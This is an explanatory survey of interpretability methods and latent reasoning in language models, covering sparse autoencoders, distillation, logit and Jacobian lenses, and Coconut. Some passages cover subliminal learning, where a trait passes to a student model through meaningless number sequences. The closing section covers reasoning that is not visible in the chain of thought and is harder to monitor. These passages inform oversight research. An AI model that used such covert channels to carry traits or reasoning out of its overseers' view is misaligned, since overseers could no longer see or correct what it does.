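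Training a second autoencoder on the same activations can produce different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

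Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

Although the individual unstable features changed direction from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the space, so they were not pure noise. For example, one run might find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). At a stricter threshold, neither direction from the first run has a close enough match in the second, but both pairs span the same plane and only divide it differently.

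One reason for such disagreements may be that some meanings are not single directions at all. Language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle. On a perfect circle, a day at angle θ would be

cos θ × u + sin θ × w

where u and w are two directions at right angles. Neither direction stands for a day. An autoencoder could describe the circle with a small group of features that are active together, or it could give each day a feature of its own. Seven separate features use only one weight at a time, so they fit the demand for sparsity better. But the list of weights then treats Monday and Tuesday as unrelated, although their neighbouring positions on the circle are part of what the model represents.

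In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the model's output smoothly, so the model evidently uses the arrangement. The autoencoders usually did something between the two solutions, spreading each curve over many overlapping features, some covering a narrow stretch and others a wide one.

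Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a partial defence of sparse autoencoders. If the reconstruction is accurate, the curve must still be there, spread over a group of features. Two runs can then divide the same curve differently without either being wrong. This spread would also explain why changing one feature often works poorly, since the change pushes the activation off the curve. They propose looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data, this recovered the original shapes. They consider it the best available option for real models, but an unreliable one, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

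### Whether the model uses a feature

Changing a feature and watching the output seems to be the most direct test of use, but it can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample that works even when the change has the predicted effect. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first records whether a sentence is positive (1) or negative (−1), but the next component ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1) by taking the vector for a negative sentence, (−1, 0), and replacing its part along that direction with the corresponding part of the positive sentence's vector, (1, 0):

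(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Raising the second number from 0 to 1 changes the output by opening a route that the model never uses by itself. It therefore only looks as if the model uses this direction to represent positive and negative sentences. To rule out this error, researchers need to check that the same route is active when nobody interferes.

A sparse autoencoder may not be the best tool for steering a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues compared methods for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. A difference of averages, computed directly from the activations as White had done for smiles, scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance. The same calculation on an autoencoder's features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

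A difference of averages needs two sets of examples, so researchers have to know beforehand what to look for. An autoencoder needs no labels and can find features that nobody thought to test for. Bhalla and colleagues mention that researchers have used autoencoders to debug deployed language models and to find possible biological markers in a model trained on epigenetic data. The features serve as suggestions that researchers can check by other means.

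## What a language model's output layer holds

A language model's output layer takes the final residual stream at the latest token, rescales it to a standard length and multiplies it by a large matrix to get the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Image classifiers end similarly, with an image class in place of each token.

The output probabilities reflect much more than the model's best guess, and other networks can learn a good deal from them. But the last layers mainly serve to pick the next token, so a plan or an intermediate result is often easier to find in earlier layers.

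### From logits to probabilities

Softmax gives option i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all options j

where z is a logit and T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the logits 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "car". At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. They add up to 171.2, so "dog" has a probability of 148.4 / 171.2, or 0.87.

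| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wolf | 3 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Car | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order. The ratio of any two probabilities depends only on the temperature and the gap between their logits. "Wolf" is 7.4 times as probable as "car" at temperature 1, and 2.7 times as probable at temperature 2.

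A person would label this photograph just "dog". The network's output also indicates that the picture looks more like a wolf than like a car.

### Teaching with small probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that much of what a confident classifier has learned lies in the ratios between its very small probabilities. A network may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is many times the probability it gives to a carrot. With handwritten digits, one 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 the reverse is true. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

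To pass this knowledge on, they trained a second network, the student, to reproduce the first one's probabilities, a method they called distillation. The training signal for each of the student's logits is

(student's probability − teacher's probability) / T

At temperature 1, the small probabilities hardly affect this signal. A student that assigns a probability of 10⁻⁷ to the first 2 being a 7 is wrong by a factor of 100, but the difference is only about a ten-millionth. At temperature 20, the teacher gives "3" about half the probability of "2" and gives "7" about a third, so the student has to learn both. After training, the student uses temperature 1 again.

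The teacher, a larger network, made 67 errors on the 10,000 digits of a standard test. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at temperature 20. Only the teacher was trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, but the smaller network evidently picked up some of what the teacher had learned from them.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because the constant it added to the logit for "3" was much too low. After they raised that constant, it got 98.6 percent of the threes right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

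Not every small probability is worth copying, though. When the student had only 30 neurons per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. At these temperatures, the most negative logits have little effect on the student's training. Those logits may be noisy, and a very small network can't learn everything.

### A hundred thousand logits from four thousand numbers

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens may compute all its logits from a vector of only 4,000 numbers. Each logit is the dot product of that vector with the weights for one token. We can get the logits in our example from a final vector of just two numbers, (2, 1):

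| Class | Weights | Logit for (2, 1) | Logit for any (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1) | 5 | 2a + b |
| Wolf | (1, 1) | 3 | a + b |
| Car | (0, 1) | 1 | b |

The logit for "wolf" is always halfway between the other two, so it adds no information. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the vector from the logits, since b is the logit for "car" and a is the logit for "wolf" minus b. The arrangement also prevents any vector from making "wolf" more probable than both "dog" and "car".

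However many prompts we run through a language model, its logits vary in at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has numbers (*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, 2026). Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) compare it to the orbit of a comet, a flat curve in three-dimensional space. The model rescales its final vector to a standard length, so the vector lies on a sphere, which the output matrix stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse.

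Each model has its own ellipse, and Finlayson and colleagues used this to identify which of four open models had produced a set of probabilities. The probabilities were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. One prediction is enough to identify a model this way if it includes the probability of every token.

Softmax discards only a constant shared by all the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 105, 103 and 101 would also give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The differences between the logits can still be recovered, because they equal the differences between the logarithms of the probabilities. In our example, b raises all three logits equally, so we can work out a from the probabilities but not b. A real model's weights would have to be arranged in a very particular way for softmax to remove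 a variable completely, as it does b.

Picking a token loses much more information. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, and the next step normally receives only that choice from the output layer, though some experimental models feed the last layer's vector back in.

### Learning from outputs that stand for nothing

In Hinton's experiments, every output had a label with the same meaning in the teacher and the student. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a digit classifier ten outputs for the digits and three more with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits, with no training signal on the three extra outputs. They then trained a student, which started from the same initial weights as the teacher, to copy only the extra outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this student classified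 over 50 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with variations. They trained the student using only random noise as input, with no pictures of digits.

| What the student did | Digits classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Copied the extra outputs, with the teacher's starting weights | 75.2 |
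| Copied them, with different starting weights | 9.5 |
| Same start, changing only the layers before the outputs | 73.1 |
| Same start, changing only the extra outputs' own weights | 8.4 |
| No training | 8.4 |

The digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same last hidden layer, so learning the digits changed the teacher's extra outputs too. For simplicity, suppose this layer is one neuron with activation g = w × x, where x is the input. The digit output is 2g and the extra output is 3g. Both networks start with w = 1, and learning the digits moves the teacher's w to 1.5.

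For the input x = 1, the teacher's extra output is 4.5 and the student's is 3. To match the teacher, the student has to raise its w to 1.5, which also raises its digit output from 2 to 3, the same as the teacher's. If the student's extra output had started as −3g instead, it would need w = −1.5 to reach 4.5. Its extra output would then match the teacher's exactly, but its digit output would be −3, the opposite of the teacher's.

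Li and colleagues derive the same result for networks with many weights. If each network takes one small training step from the same start, the student's digit logits change by roughly

η × M × Mᵀ × u

where u is the change that the correct label called for in the teacher's digit logits, η is a small positive constant, and the matrix M depends on the weights and the inputs. A matrix multiplied by its own transpose can't reverse a direction, since

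u · (M Mᵀ u) = ‖Mᵀu‖² ≥ 0

so copying the extra outputs never pushes the student's digit logits against u. With different starting weights, the two factors are no longer transposes of each other, and this guarantee disappears.

Real training takes many steps, in which the weights drift and other pictures interfere. Kitkana and Arora (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026) found that the student's updates still stayed weakly aligned with learning the digits throughout training, and that this alignment contributed to what the student learned.

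Language models show a similar effect. Li and colleagues told a Qwen2.5-7B model to prefer cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose "cat" 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent for the original model and 2.9 percent for a copy trained on numbers from a model with no preference.

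In another version, the student had to match randomly chosen numbers from the 3,584 in the teacher's hidden state. It chose "cat" only about 6 percent of the time when it matched one number, but 50 to 63 percent of the time when it matched two to five. The preference must have left traces throughout the vector, in numbers that nobody would pick out as standing for cats.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a test like the one with cats can't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of a cat. The digit classifier and the language model may learn in different ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect in language models to a single vector that the student learns to add to its activations, but reports that the digit classifier couldn't learn anything from a similar adjustment.

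The digit experiment shows most clearly that the effect depends on a shared starting point. For language models, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports only that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. Hinton's student had fewer neurons than its teacher, so the two could not have started from the same weights, but the student could still learn from the labelled outputs. An output can therefore carry more information than its labels indicate, but a reader can use that information only if it shares a code with the network, such as the labels or the starting weights.

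### Reading earlier layers as if they were the last

The residual stream has the same length after every layer, so we can multiply it by the output matrix at any layer, not just the last:

logits at layer k = W × (stream after layer k)

This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The post applies it to a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The early layers often gave nonsense such as "Garland", or a word of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers, the token the model would finally choose was usually among the leading candidates. After the fragment "aut", for example, the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", for "autoregressive".

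A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. As nostalgebraist notes, a model could rotate its vector at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the output matrix would then produce nonsense at every layer except the last. The lens works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the encoding is unlikely to change much between layers.

Some models change it anyway. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. To correct for this, Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a small translator for each layer:

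logits at layer k = W × (Aₖ × stream after layer k + bₖ)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the constants b until the result matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The tuned lens gave sensible predictions from GPT-Neo's earlier layers, and the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

But this training goal can also lead a translator to report an answer that the model has not yet computed. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a middle layer may represent "spider" before the model has worked out "8". A translator trained to predict the final answer gets a better score by turning signs of a spider into "8". A probe that learns the task itself has the same problem. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this problem as a tendency to skip ahead to the final answer.

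Neither lens shows whether the model uses the information the lens finds. The logit lens can also miss information that isn't in the form of a next token. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text repeats a phrase that ends in "plasma", and the lens gives "plasma" only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it.

### What an activation disposes a model to say

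In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a lens that measures the effect of an activation on the model's later output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the stream at one layer and token would change the final stream at that token and all later ones. They average the result over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

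Jₖ = average of (change in final stream / change in stream after layer k)

Mathematicians call such a table of rates of change a Jacobian, and the method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Applying it to an activation gives a ranked list of tokens:

scores = softmax(W × rescaled(Jₖ × stream after layer k))

If J leaves the vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Averaging over many contexts removes what is specific to how the model uses an activation in one prompt, and leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

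The method gives each token a direction in the stream. The "J-space" is the set of vectors that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but interventions on it have large effects. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, while leaving the rest of the activation alone, changed the answer from 8 to 6.

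They repeated this kind of exchange on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted on 54 percent of them for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate step took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the answers did, by a median of about 17 percent of its depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has reached "8", which counts against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer.

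Gurnee and colleagues also represented the intermediate steps with averages of activations, a method that doesn't rely on the lens. They split each average into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Exchanging the part inside changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions, and exchanging the part outside changed it in 28 percent. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when they stopped the relevant J-space directions from changing in later layers, so most of the outside part's effect passed through the J-space.

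### The last layer and the middle layers

The lens's list at the last layer often lacks these intermediate steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first about 70 percent of the way through Opus 4.5's layers, and 42 first somewhat later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers.

Results can also disappear when they are unrelated to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence that included "hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook", the J-lens gave "nine" in some of the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying, and the leading tokens showed no sign of the arithmetic.

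The transformer's design helps explain this. When the model processes later tokens, it can use what the earlier layers computed at the current token, but not what the last layer added there. The last layer's contribution affects only the logits at the current position, so training shapes it to predict the next token.

The most useful readings from Sonnet 4.5 came from layers about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. In this range, the lens's top-ranked words tended to stay the same from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they changed with every token, and the lens became much better at predicting the next token.

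What can be read from a vector also depends on its position in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to silently count the characters in each line, "forty" appeared in the middle layers at the line break after a line of 40 characters. In another test, the model's planned rhyme was visible at the start of the line it was about to write. The final vector at the last token of a prompt may mathematically determine the whole prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, but that doesn't mean that the output layer can express such results from it.

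### What the J-lens misses

A model can also use information that never shows up in the J-lens. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked for the count. Changing those numbers changed its answer, but the same change did not affect where it broke lines.

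A word can also appear in the J-lens without affecting the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared there whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name the language as French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish after the same change. The researchers conclude that the J-space matters for reporting information and reasoning with it flexibly, while more routine processing can bypass the J-space.

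The lens works poorly for ideas that have no single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. The first, "photo", could begin many other words. A list of tokens also doesn't show how the ideas are related. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a true statement or a false one. In the first third of the model's layers, the lists are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect what is there.

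Averaging over all contexts may lose information too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries a finer version that sorts each layer's activations into eight groups, averages each group separately and combines the results.

Results depend heavily on which words one looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens just before a model's reply to predict whether the reply would contain a particular marker. Anthropic's way of reading the lens had a median score of 0.53 across four sets of prompts, on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.72, but even that list did no better than chance on one set.

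## Vectors fed back as steps of reasoning

In his 2015 talk at the Royal Society, Hinton suggested that a network could learn to reason from documents represented as sequences of sentence vectors. In December 2024, researchers at Meta published two systems that work through sequences of vectors. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is a language model that takes its final hidden state, instead of a word, as its next input. The Large Concept Model predicts the vector of the next sentence from the vectors of the sentences before it.

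Coconut did much better than written reasoning on one logic task and worse on arithmetic. It is less clear that the models use the vectors to reason, because in one later experiment four models answered about as accurately with vectors taken from other questions as with vectors from the question being asked.

### From written steps to vectors

A language model usually reasons by writing. After each token, it goes through this sequence:

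final vector → logits → one token → that token's embedding → next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut out the middle:

final vector → next input

The final vector has as many numbers as an embedding, so it can be fed back as input, and the model has already rescaled it to a moderate size. Special markers show where the vectors begin and end. After the last vector, the model goes back to producing words and gives its answer.

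An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. One of their arithmetic problems is about a man who cuts his grass to 2 inches. The grass grows half an inch a month, he has it cut again when it reaches 4 inches, and each cut costs $100. How much does he pay per year? At each stage, two vectors replace one more written step:

| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
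|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 1 | 2 vectors; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 2 | 4 vectors; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 3 | 6 vectors; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 4 | 6 vectors |

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the error that training reduces at stage k as

−log p(steps k + 1 to M | question, hₖ)

where M is the number of written steps and hₖ is the latest vector. No term compares the vectors with the steps they replaced. Training only propagates the errors in the remaining words back through the vectors. That paper describes hₖ as a compressed version of the missing steps, but Hao and colleagues stress that their training doesn't ask for one. At stage 2, for example, the model has to write "12 / 4 = 3" next. It needs the 4 from the second missing step, but it no longer needs the 2 from the first.

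### Arithmetic and logic

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on two logic tasks with invented words. ProntoQA gives a list of rules and asks whether a statement is true. ProsQA, which they created, gives facts such as "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus", then asks, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. A ProsQA problem has 36 links on average, most of which don't help reach the answer, and the shortest route to the answer takes about four steps.

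The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the average number of tokens and vectors the model produced. The count excludes filler tokens because they are the same for every problem.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Trained to answer directly | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
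| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |
| Stages, with filler tokens for vectors | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |
| Stages, with nothing for vectors | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |

Coconut used six vectors on every task. On ProsQA it was almost 20 points more accurate than written reasoning and took a third of the time. On arithmetic it was about 9 points less accurate than written reasoning, but twice as accurate as the model trained to answer directly.

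The last two rows show where these gains came from. On ProsQA, a model trained in the same stages but without vectors scored 95.5 percent, so the vectors added only 1.5 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not be what limits a model on the logic tasks. On arithmetic, the vectors added 12.5 points over staged training alone and 10 points over filler tokens.

The comparison with filler tokens matters because any extra token gives a transformer more room to compute. Later tokens can read a filler token's residual stream, but its final vector never returns to the first layer. In a model with 32 layers, six fed-back vectors let a calculation pass through 7 × 32 = 224 layers in sequence, while any number of filler tokens lets it pass through only 32. The 10-point gain on arithmetic is therefore good evidence that feeding the vector back helped.

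The method has not scaled up well so far. Compared with answering directly, Coconut with one vector per step raised Llama 3.2-3B's arithmetic score from 26.0 to 31.7 percent, but Llama 3-8B's only from 42.2 to 43.6 percent. Hao and colleagues think larger models may be harder to adapt to reasoning in vectors because they have been trained on so much more language. Using three vectors per step made GPT-2's training unstable.

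### Several paths in one vector

A written step commits the model to one option, whereas a vector could keep several. Suppose "lempus" has the direction (1, 0) and "grimpus" has (0, 1). A model that writes "lempus" gets (1, 0) as its next input. If it feeds back a vector such as (0.6, 0.5) instead, its next pass can follow both. Hao and colleagues believe that Coconut does this on ProsQA, and they compare it to breadth-first search, which explores all the branches of a tree one level at a time.

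To check, they made the model switch to words early and looked at the probability it gave to each concept it might name first. In one problem about Alex, four concepts were one step away. After one vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus", so the model had not settled on "lempus" after the first vector.

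Across the test problems, the second and third candidates had sizeable probabilities after the first vector and smaller ones after the second. The model also evaluated concepts more accurately when they were near the end of a chain. Hao and colleagues argue that this is why delaying the choice helps.

These results are consistent with a search, but they don't establish one. A language model spreads its probability over several options before every word, so the spread after the first vector could be ordinary uncertainty. The move from "lempus" to "rorpus" also doesn't show that the first vector stored "grimpus" as an alternative, because the second pass can reread the whole question and work out the route from it. And a model without vectors solved 95.5 percent of the same problems, so any search they require can apparently take place within the layers. A more direct test would be to remove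 the "grimpus" direction from the first vector and check whether "rorpus" disappears.

Hao and colleagues kept the search interpretation when they revised the paper in August 2026. They cite later theoretical work showing that vectors combining several paths can, in principle, be more efficient than written steps on some tasks.

### Predicting the next sentence's vector

The Large Concept Model is closer to what Hinton described. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, treat each sentence as one "concept". Their system has three parts:

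sentences → encoder → vectors → concept model → next vector → decoder → next sentence

The encoder and decoder come from *SONAR* (2023), an earlier project that maps written and spoken sentences in many languages to vectors in a single space. Only the concept model between them is new. It never handles words, so it can take in a document in one language and continue it in another. Hinton had hoped for a language-independent vector of this kind.

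Predicting a vector is harder than it sounds, because a text can continue in more than one way. Suppose that after "She opened the door", two sentences are equally likely, "The room was empty" with the vector (1, 0) and "Her brother was waiting" with (0, 1). A model trained to minimise the squared distance to the right vector can choose either sentence or the point between them:

| Prediction | Error if the room is empty | Error if the brother is there | Average |
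|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The midpoint has the lower average error, so training pushes the model towards it, even though it may not be the vector of any sentence. The decoder will still turn it into words, which may be fluent but not fit the story. A token model avoids this problem because it gives each option a probability and then picks one.

Barrault and colleagues tried squared distance and two alternatives. The first, diffusion, starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps, so separate runs can produce different sentences. The second restricts the vectors to combinations of codes from a fixed list, which makes choosing a vector more like choosing a token. They trained these versions with 1.6 billion parameters, then enlarged one design to 7 billion.

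Small errors in predicted sentence vectors can also add up, because unless the system uses a list of codes, nothing moves a slightly wrong vector back to a real sentence's vector before the next prediction. A language model that predicts tokens doesn't have this problem, since its output is always a real token and therefore a valid input for the next step.

The large version did better than existing models of its size at summarising text in many languages it had not been specifically trained on. According to InfoQ (2025), it beat Llama-3.1-8B on XLSum, a set of news summaries. SONAR had already learned to handle 200 written languages, which probably helped a lot. Meta's researchers acknowledged that there was "a long path" to matching the best language models.

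A successor, *SONAR-LLM* (2025), still predicts sentence vectors, but its training measures the error in the words decoded from them. A vector that decodes to the wrong sentence counts as wrong even if it lies close to the right vector, so training no longer rewards the midpoint between two possible next sentences for being near both. The researchers tested the model only in English and expect no fundamentally new abilities from it.

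### Swapping and shifting the vectors

If Coconut's vectors carry its reasoning, it should do badly when given the vectors from another question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on ProntoQA, both with written steps and with five Coconut vectors. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and randomly swapped the steps or vectors between questions. All figures are percentages.

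| Model | Written steps: own | Written steps: swapped | Answers changed | Vectors: own | Vectors: swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

Swapping the written steps cost the models between 19 and 50 points. Swapping the vectors never cost more than 3.4.

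In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a probe to find a direction for a happy personality, then shifted either the written steps' activations or the vectors in that direction. The share of Qwen's answers that expressed the personality rose from 8 to 94 percent with written steps and from 7.5 to 9.5 percent with vectors. A third experiment, on whether the model treats a request as harmful, was less consistent. Shifting the written steps' activations worked far better than shifting the vectors in both Llama models, but in Qwen the success rates were 11.9 percent with written steps and 9.6 percent with vectors.

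Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are "uninterpretable placeholders" and that the model answers without them. They also planted misleading clues, for example by making some answer options correct more often, and found that Coconut models relied heavily on these clues.

The swap is strong evidence that the vectors hardly matter in the models tested. But the choice of tasks made this outcome likely. Hao's results show that a model can learn ProntoQA well without vectors, so training on it does little to make a model use them. Many MMLU questions test knowledge more than step-by-step reasoning, and the personality task tests neither. Doing the same swap on arithmetic would be a fairer test of Coconut, because the vectors had raised the score there by 10 points over filler tokens.

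*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) finds that the vectors' influence on the answer varies between models, along a continuum from hardly any to strong. It tests this by removing vectors and by tracing how changes to them affect the output. Vectors with little influence often stay nearly the same from step to step, while influential ones change in a more structured way. A model whose six vectors are almost identical is not carrying out six distinct steps of reasoning.

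### Reading the steps

The simplest way to read a fed-back vector is to multiply it by the output matrix, as the logit lens does. When Hao and colleagues did this for an arithmetic problem, the first vector gave numbers that occur as intermediate results. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) first checks whether several models of this type need their vectors. Where they do, the vectors often yield the steps of the correct solution.

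*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map can accurately reconstruct the written steps from the vectors, and describes the vectors as "compressed yet faithful encodings" of the reasoning. Because a probe can't show whether the model uses the information it recovers, the paper also reports a separate causal test.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) is more sceptical of this work. It points out that the output matrix recovers only fragments, that finding a whole chain of steps requires a search through possible chains, and that even a complete chain may not be the one the answer depends on. The paper's own model has a decoder that turns the vectors into written reasoning. In a strict test that required every intermediate result to appear in the right order, the model passed on about half of the questions, more often than any model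 it was compared with.

The study also tests whether the answer follows the decoded steps, using pairs of questions that differ in one intermediate value. In the lawn problem, for example, if the grass grew a full inch a month, it would need cutting every 2 months instead of every 4, and the yearly cost would rise from $300 to $600. The decoded steps usually contained the new value, and the answer agreed with them far more often than in the other models. This agreement is better evidence that the model uses its vectors than reconstruction alone, because a model that ignored them would not be expected to show it unless the vectors and the answer each followed separately from the question.

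### Unwritten reasoning in current models

No leading developer has announced a flagship model that replaces its written reasoning with Coconut's vectors. But on 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses a related technique called "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. In this design, the stream passes through some of the same layers more than once before the model chooses a token. Like Coconut, it sends a vector back to an earlier layer, but the loop ends within a single token, and the model still writes out its longer reasoning.

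How much this matters depends on the number of passes. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". By comparison, six Coconut vectors would multiply a model's depth by seven. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which might copy the technique and take it further.

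Ordinary transformers can also do some reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that language models answer more questions correctly when the same filler tokens follow every question. Those tokens can't contain anything about a particular problem, so the model must be doing useful computation in the streams they add. The most helpful tokens differ between models, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from their meaning in English.

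The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The previous best among the models tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

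Looping may account for part of this increase, but models would probably have improved without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes help too. Pachocki expects written reasoning to become harder to rely on for reasons unrelated to architecture.

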